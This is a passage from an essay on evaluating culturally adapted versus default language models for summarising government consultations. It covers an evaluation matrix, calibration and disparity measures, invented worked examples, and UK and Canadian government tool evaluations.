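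The organisers still had to choose the participants, combine similar proposals and decide how to count the votes. They sorted voters into groups with similar opinions and favoured rules that all the groups supported. A simple version of this method scores each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. Suppose 80 non-Māori and 20 Māori New Zealanders vote on three rules, and the sorting happens to put them in those two groups.

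| Rule (invented figures) | Non-Māori agree | Māori agree | Overall vote | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the law politely | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.81 |
| Treat iwi as one interest group among many | 65% | 5% | 53% | 0.03 |
| Treat tino rangatiratanga as a claim to authority | 35% | 95% | 47% | 0.33 |

With an ordinary majority vote, the rule that nearly all the Māori voters reject would pass, and the rule about tino rangatiratanga, which nearly all of them support, would fail. The group score prevents the first outcome but not the second, because the tino rangatiratanga rule still scores far below the one about politeness. If the organisers adopt only rules with broad support, the model will follow the politeness rule but still use its default for the Treaty.

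The ministry could instead let iwi and hapū write the rules for submissions that rely on te Tiriti. It would have to decide which iwi and hapū to involve and what to do if they disagreed. Publishing the rules with their authors' names and any dissent would help others challenge those decisions. This option has a better claim to legitimacy than the others, provided the authors can revise the rules and the ministry has to follow them. Otherwise, it would be the tokenistic consultation that Zaghouani warns against.

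### Does the two-way choice survive?

A chatbot can use clarifying questions and scope statements in every country without changing anything for a particular one. Zaghouani could still call them forms of explicit adaptation. But if "adaptation" is that broad, the premise means little more than that a model's norms are either hidden or not, which is no reason to build a local version.

The two-way choice therefore doesn't survive as Zaghouani states it. A more accurate premise would be:

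4. Someone has to decide what a model does when nobody has specified a viewpoint, and can do so openly or silently. Adaptation is one way to make that decision, and it can also happen silently.

For most chatbot questions, asking the user or stating what an answer assumes should be enough. The nurse doesn't need a national model to find out about overtime. A ministry that uses a model to sort letters has to adapt it well enough to recognise Treaty claims, or have people read the letters. If the ministry only warns that the model misreads those claims, a hapū's submission can still end up in the wrong category.

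## How to compare the default with an adaptation

A ministry that has adapted its model still has to test whether the new version sorts letters better than the old one. It could unintentionally bias that test. Checking only whether a version handles local terms correctly will almost certainly favor the adaptation, and checking only whether anyone local has tampered with the model will favor the default.

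A fair test gives both versions the same comments and the same instructions, apart from the adaptation. The people judging the results shouldn't know which version produced them. The ministry should decide beforehand what counts as an error and how much each kind of error matters, so that it can't later pick the standard that favours the version it likes. It should also run each version several times with reworded prompts, because wording can greatly affect the answers.

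### Zaghouani's matrix

Zaghouani's "evaluation matrix" lists things to test in models that claim to be culturally adapted, but it works for unadapted models too. The table in his paper has eight dimensions, though he mentions nine in the text beside it. Most of the examples of failure below come from cases discussed earlier.

| Dimension | What it measures | What failure could look like |
|---|---|---|
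| Pragmatic competence | Whether the model grasps hints, irony and polite disagreement | It counts sarcastic thanks to a minister as support |
| Genre recognition | Whether it can handle sermons, testimony and poems as well as speeches and news | It files a sermon under extremism |
| Ontology alignment | Whether it keeps apart concepts that differ between societies | It treats shura as plain deliberation |
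| Multilingual robustness | Whether it works equally well across languages, dialects and registers | It drops points that people make in dialect |
| Calibration and uncertainty | Whether its confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it holds back when unsure | It is 90 per cent sure about comments it often misreads |
| Cultural fidelity | Whether a summary keeps the meaning, dissent and moral vocabulary of the original | It turns a religious duty into a "preference" |
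| Democratic safety | Whether its errors make some groups harder to hear | It loses twice as many comments from one language group |
| Contestability and accountability | Whether people can challenge a result and get it corrected | Nobody can find out why a comment got its label |

Zaghouani suggests a method for each row. For pragmatic competence, local annotators write pairs of sentences, such as sincere and sarcastic thanks, that differ in a single cue. For ontology alignment, experts judge whether two concepts are equivalent and record where they disagree. In his Swiss example, the experts would check how a model handles "cantonal autonomy", which he says carries different institutional weight for German and French speakers.

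The importance of each row depends on the job. Zaghouani puts cultural fidelity and democratic safety first for summaries of public consultations, and pragmatic competence and multilingual robustness first for content moderation. He asks evaluators to explain their choice of weights in writing. For anything above minimal risk, he also wants them to test at least three dimensions using both numbers and close reading.

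An adapted model has an advantage on ontology alignment and cultural fidelity, because both measure closeness to local meanings. That seems fair when the task requires local understanding. But it makes the democratic safety row especially important, since a model can move closer to what most people mean while no longer representing what everyone else means.

### Calibration and disparity

Zaghouani names two measures without giving their formulas. The first, expected calibration error, checks whether a model that is 90 per cent sure is right 90 per cent of the time. An evaluator sorts the model's answers into groups by confidence, compares each group's average confidence with the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps:

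ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here n is the total number of answers and nₘ is the number in group m, so larger groups count for more. A score of 0 is perfect.

An evaluator has to calculate calibration error separately for each language, because a perfect overall score can hide a serious problem in one of them. Suppose a model labels 800 comments in one language and 200 in another, with 90 per cent confidence in every label. It gets 760 of the first group right (95 per cent) and 140 of the second (70 per cent). Overall, 900 of the 1,000 labels are correct, so the calibration error is 0. Calculated separately, the error is 0.05 for the first language and 0.20 for the second, where the model is far too confident.

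The disparity ratio compares how often a model fails two groups:

disparity ratio = error rate for group A / error rate for group B

A ratio of 1 means equal error rates. For summaries, the most useful error rate is usually the false-negative rate, which is the number of comments the model missed divided by the number it should have represented.

The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) provides figures for this formula. The Incubator, a British government unit, tested its consultation tool on responses to a plan to reform disability benefits. Reviewers changed the tool's labels on 27.0 per cent of responses from people who reported a disability or health condition and 27.6 per cent of responses from people who reported none. The ratio is 0.98, so on this measure the tool treated the two groups almost identically.

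### An invented consultation

Suppose a country has two official languages, Northern and Southern, and its government wants to take control of schools away from the regions. It receives 1,000 comments on the plan. The ministry summarises them once with an unadapted model and once with a version it has trained further on its own past consultation reports. Readers from both language groups then check whether each comment's main point appears in each summary.

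| Comments (invented figures) | Number | Represented by the unadapted version | Represented by the adapted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern, for the plan | 700 | 580 | 665 |
| Northern, against | 100 | 80 | 60 |
| Southern, for the plan | 100 | 60 | 95 |
| Southern, against | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 790 | 870 |

The adapted version represents 80 more comments than the default. The total rises from 660 to 725 in Northern and from 130 to 145 in Southern, so a ministry that broke its results down only by language would conclude that everyone had gained.

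In both languages, though, the summary left out more of the comments opposing the plan. The share of opposing comments it included fell from 75 to 55 per cent, while the share of supporting comments it included rose from 80 to 95 per cent. Perhaps the old reports rarely quoted opponents, and the model learned to leave them out.

Which version is better depends on how much each side's comments count. Let w be the weight on supporters:

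score = w × share of supporters represented + (1 − w) × share of opponents represented

If every comment counts equally, w is 0.8, because supporters wrote 800 of the 1,000 comments, and the adapted version wins by 0.87 to 0.79. If the two sides count equally, w is 0.5 and the unadapted version wins by 0.775 to 0.75. The adapted version wins when w is above about 0.57.

A consultation isn't a vote, so the ministry needn't count every comment equally. People choose whether to respond, so the share of responses that hold a view is a poor guide to the share of the public that does, as the British Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) points out. An official who already knows that her plan is popular will also learn more from a new objection than from another comment in support. Both points favour giving objections at least half the weight, in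 which case the ministry should keep the unadapted version or fix the adapted one.

Zaghouani's advice doesn't settle the matter, because his rubric for cultural fidelity includes both keeping the meaning and keeping the dissent. Within a single row of the matrix, the adapted version could do better on meaning and worse on dissent. A ministry could avoid weights by setting a limit, such as losing no more than 30 per cent of any side's comments, but someone would still have to choose the limit. Only the unadapted version meets this one. If the limit also applied to each language, the unadapted version would fail too, since it loses 35 per cent of Southern comments.

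An evaluator should always report error rates beside the disparity ratio, because the ratio can rise even when both groups lose fewer comments. Between Southern and Northern speakers, it rises from 2.0 to 2.9 because Northern speakers' losses fall by a larger proportion than Southern speakers' losses. Between opponents and supporters, it rises from 1.25 to 9, but here opponents are worse off. The share of comments they lose rises from 25 to 45 per cent, while the share supporters lose falls from 20 to 5 per cent.

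### Whose reading counts as correct?

All of these figures depend on the panel's judgement. Suppose the adapted version's summary does include 40 of the 50 opposing Southern comments that the panel counted as lost, but presents them as complaints about school buses. The writers had argued that an old settlement gives their region authority over its schools, and the panel counted their comments as lost because the summary left out that claim.

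A constitutional lawyer who thinks the settlement has no legal force might disagree and count all 40 comments as represented, on the grounds that the ministry only needed to hear the bus complaints. The adapted version would then represent 150 of the 200 opposing comments. The unadapted version would also represent 150, because its missing comments don't appear in any form. The adapted version would therefore rank higher with any weight above zero on supporters, even though neither summary had changed.

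A historian could explain what the settlement meant to the people who signed it, and would probably side with the panel. A survey is poorly suited to this task, even setting aside doubts about how reliably surveys capture values. It can estimate how many people in the country support the plan, but it can't show whether a summary reflects what a particular letter meant. If the ministry judged summaries against a survey, a summary that left out most of the opposition might look more accurate because few people in the country shared those views.

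Choosing between these judges means again choosing who defines local norms, even if a ministry calls the exercise a test. New Zealand's ministry checked its model against labels from its own staff, so a hapū that thought the staff misread letters would learn nothing from a good match.

Expert standards can also hide disagreement. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models label 1,260 comments on an American rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food stamps. When the models could name the main argument freely, they gave at least three different readings of 78 per cent of the comments. When they had to use a list of 17 categories from nutrition experts, that share fell to 12 per cent. Najera and colleagues think the list suppressed the disagreement without resolving it, because the models could no longer express their different readings.

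The same study shows why a ministry shouldn't test only whether a model can tell support from opposition. All four models did this correctly for more than 90 per cent of the 150 comments checked, but their accuracy ranged from 41 to 70 per cent when they had to pick an argument from the experts' list. Two versions of a model could score the same on the first test and still give a minister different accounts of why people objected.

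Whoever makes the comparison also has to decide who the minority is. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 models summarised Americans' opinions, and defined minority opinions in two ways. In one, people reported that they disagreed with most Americans. In the other, software picked out comments with unusual content. By either definition, the summaries generally represented minority opinions less well, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small model trained on human ratings did the scoring, and it agreed with people only moderately, so the exact gap is uncertain. Fewer than 10 per cent of the people in either group belonged to both, so a ministry that protected people who feel outnumbered could still lose the most unusual arguments.

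In New Zealand, supporters of the minister's bill were the smallest group, so a rule protecting minority comments would have protected them. Nearly everyone else would have come under a rule protecting criticism of the government.

### What governments have tested

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of adapted and unadapted versions of a deployed system using the matrix or a similar method. Governments have evaluated single tools, though, and their methods have problems that a comparison would need to avoid.

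In the largest evaluation, by the Incubator for AI, 125 people checked 87,738 responses. Reviewers saw the tool's labels and changed any they disagreed with. They left the labels unchanged for 73 per cent of responses, while pairs of reviewers gave identical labels to 65 per cent. The Incubator concluded that the tool was at least as good as a human process.

That comparison favours the tool. If two reviewers each independently keep 73 per cent of the tool's labels, both will keep the same label only 53 per cent of the time (0.73 × 0.73). Unless they also make many identical corrections, they will agree with the tool more often than with each other. The two percentages being compared also come from different phases, and policy staff revised the list of themes in between.

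The Department for Transport tested its own tool both ways, using the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a tool misses themes or adds wrong ones. The tool scored 0.75 against labels that people made without seeing its output, and 0.93 against labels that people made by correcting its output. The two tests used different questions, so the method doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap, but the department warns that reviewers may stick close to whatever they see first. If reviewers compared an adapted and an unadapted model by correcting the adapted model's labels, the adapted model would have a large advantage.

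The two evaluations also treat rare views differently. To check whether its tool ranked themes correctly, the Incubator left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5 per cent of responses to a question. That keeps small changes from distorting the ranking, but the tool could miss an objection raised by 4 per cent of respondents without affecting the result. Reviewers added 19,047 labels and removed only 6,498, so the tool omitted correct labels more often than it applied wrong ones. The Department for Transport uses its tool to search separately for rare themes, which it calls "golden insights", but staff can drop any they consider irrelevant.

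Canada comes closest to the invented example, because it has two official languages and used models on a real consultation. In October 2025, more than 11,300 people answered questions about the country's AI strategy. The innovation department, ISED, classified the answers with models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to its *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026). Meridian Source's *Ottawa using AI to review public comments on its national AI strategy* reports that the government also used AI to translate comments.

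ISED says its system classified answers correctly at least 90 per cent of the time. Neither the English report nor the French edition, ISED's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), gives separate figures for each language. If a tenth of the answers were in French, the system could have been right 92 per cent of the time in English and 72 per cent in French, and still 90 per cent overall. Nothing suggests there was such a gap, but the published figure doesn't rule it out.

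The weighting of responses also mattered in Canada's AI consultation. *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, by the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, found that the public was torn between AI's economic promise and its risks. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, the minister's office didn't comment. The official summary says that people were divided, but its conclusion reports "general consensus" that trust depends on things like certification standards and independent audits. In *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, the law professor Scassa calls that consensus "rather convenient" because it matches where the government was probably already heading.

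### Who chose, and can anyone undo it?

A version can do well in every test even if nobody had the right to choose it. Anyone comparing the two versions should therefore ask four further questions about each.

The first thing to compare is who chose each version. For an adapted model, this includes whoever wrote the local rules or picked the training examples. For an unadapted model, it includes the developer and the official who decided that no adaptation was necessary. That official's name belongs in the file as much as the name of someone who commissions a local version.

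The comparison should also cover whether anyone documented the choice publicly. Britain publishes records of the algorithms its departments use. DSIT's *Consult*, the record for the Incubator's tool, states that no citizens interact with the tool and that it makes no policy decisions. Even if both statements are true, the tool can still affect how officials see a citizen's comment. Canada named its models and published the comments, but an opinion piece, BetaKit's *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start*, argues that the prompts, classification criteria and checking methods remain unclear. An unadapted model needs the same documentation as an adapted one, since its prompts and categories also shape the summary.

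People must also be able to contest the result. A commenter has to be able to see which label her comment received, tell someone why it is wrong, and get the summary corrected before the minister decides. Zaghouani suggests recording how appeals turn out, how long corrections take, and whether the same failure recurs. Outsiders can help if they have the data. Scassa says a colleague, Michael Geist, put reports by the strategy's expert task force through two other models and concluded that the government had softened disagreements. Those models have their own defaults, so Geist's version isn't necessarily right, but he could challenge the government's account without a long effort to get the reports because the government had published them.

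The last point of comparison is how easily the ministry can undo its choice. It can delete a paragraph of local instructions in a minute, and it can abandon further training if it has kept the original model. An unadapted model may be harder to restore. Lu and colleagues note that a dedicated copy of a model is more stable than ordinary access through a provider's interface, where the model can change unexpectedly. A ministry that relies on ordinary access could therefore find that its default treats Treaty claims differently, even though nobody in the country decided on the change. Going back to an earlier version helps only if the ministry has kept the original comments and the law hasn't yet passed.

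### Who has to prove what?

Tests are often inconclusive, so it matters which side has to prove its case. Suppose only 20 of the comments on the school plan had opposed it, and the unadapted version represented 15 of them and the adapted version 11. The gap is still 20 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 29 points either way, so neither side can prove its case. The ministry then adopts the adaptation if critics have to show that it loses dissent, but keeps the unadapted version if the ministry has to show that the adaptation doesn't.

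Zaghouani calls adaptation a prerequisite for trustworthy use, which puts the burden of proof on people who want to leave a model unadapted. A developer might answer that whoever proposes a change, and wants money for it, should show that it helps. That rule is reasonable for most spending, but applying it here assumes that the unadapted model is already the normal arrangement.

In a ministry, staff usually read the letters before a model is introduced, so the adapted and unadapted versions are both proposals to replace that work. Officials who want to use either one should have to show that it represents people's views about as well as the staff did, and having fewer local changes shouldn't count in the unadapted version's favour. A default may not protect dissent, even in the country where it was developed. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, asked models for feedback on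 proposed American regulations and compared it with comments that people had submitted. Most of the models agreed most with government commenters and least with labour unions, and telling a model to play a particular kind of person didn't remove the skew. Writing feedback is a different task from summarising it, but a ministry should find out whether the same skew affects its summaries.

When people already use a chatbot by choice, the burden of justification falls more heavily on whoever wants to replace it. A government that wants to replace the global version with a local one would be removing an option, and it may benefit from the local version's answers. It should have to show what people gain and publish enough for them to check that claim. A company that adds a local version alongside the global one needs much less justification.

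The evidence required should also increase with the power involved. A council summarising 50 comments about a playground can have someone read them all afterwards. A ministry that decides land claims from two-line summaries should require strong evidence for either version, and if neither has it, people should read the claims themselves.

The matrix itself isn't neutral. Its democratic safety row counts the loss of a group's comments as a failure, which assumes that every group should be heard. A government that sees public dissent as a threat to harmony could set w to 1, so that only supporters count, and the adapted version would then score higher, 0.95 to 0.80.

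An evaluator has a good answer to such a government when the job is a consultation. A government that invites everyone to comment has promised to listen, so testing whether their comments reach the minister holds it to that promise. The answer is weaker for other jobs. If a palace asks for a chatbot that explains how to address the king, nobody has promised to hear both sides, and an evaluator who marks the chatbot down for ignoring republicans would have to defend that standard on other grounds.
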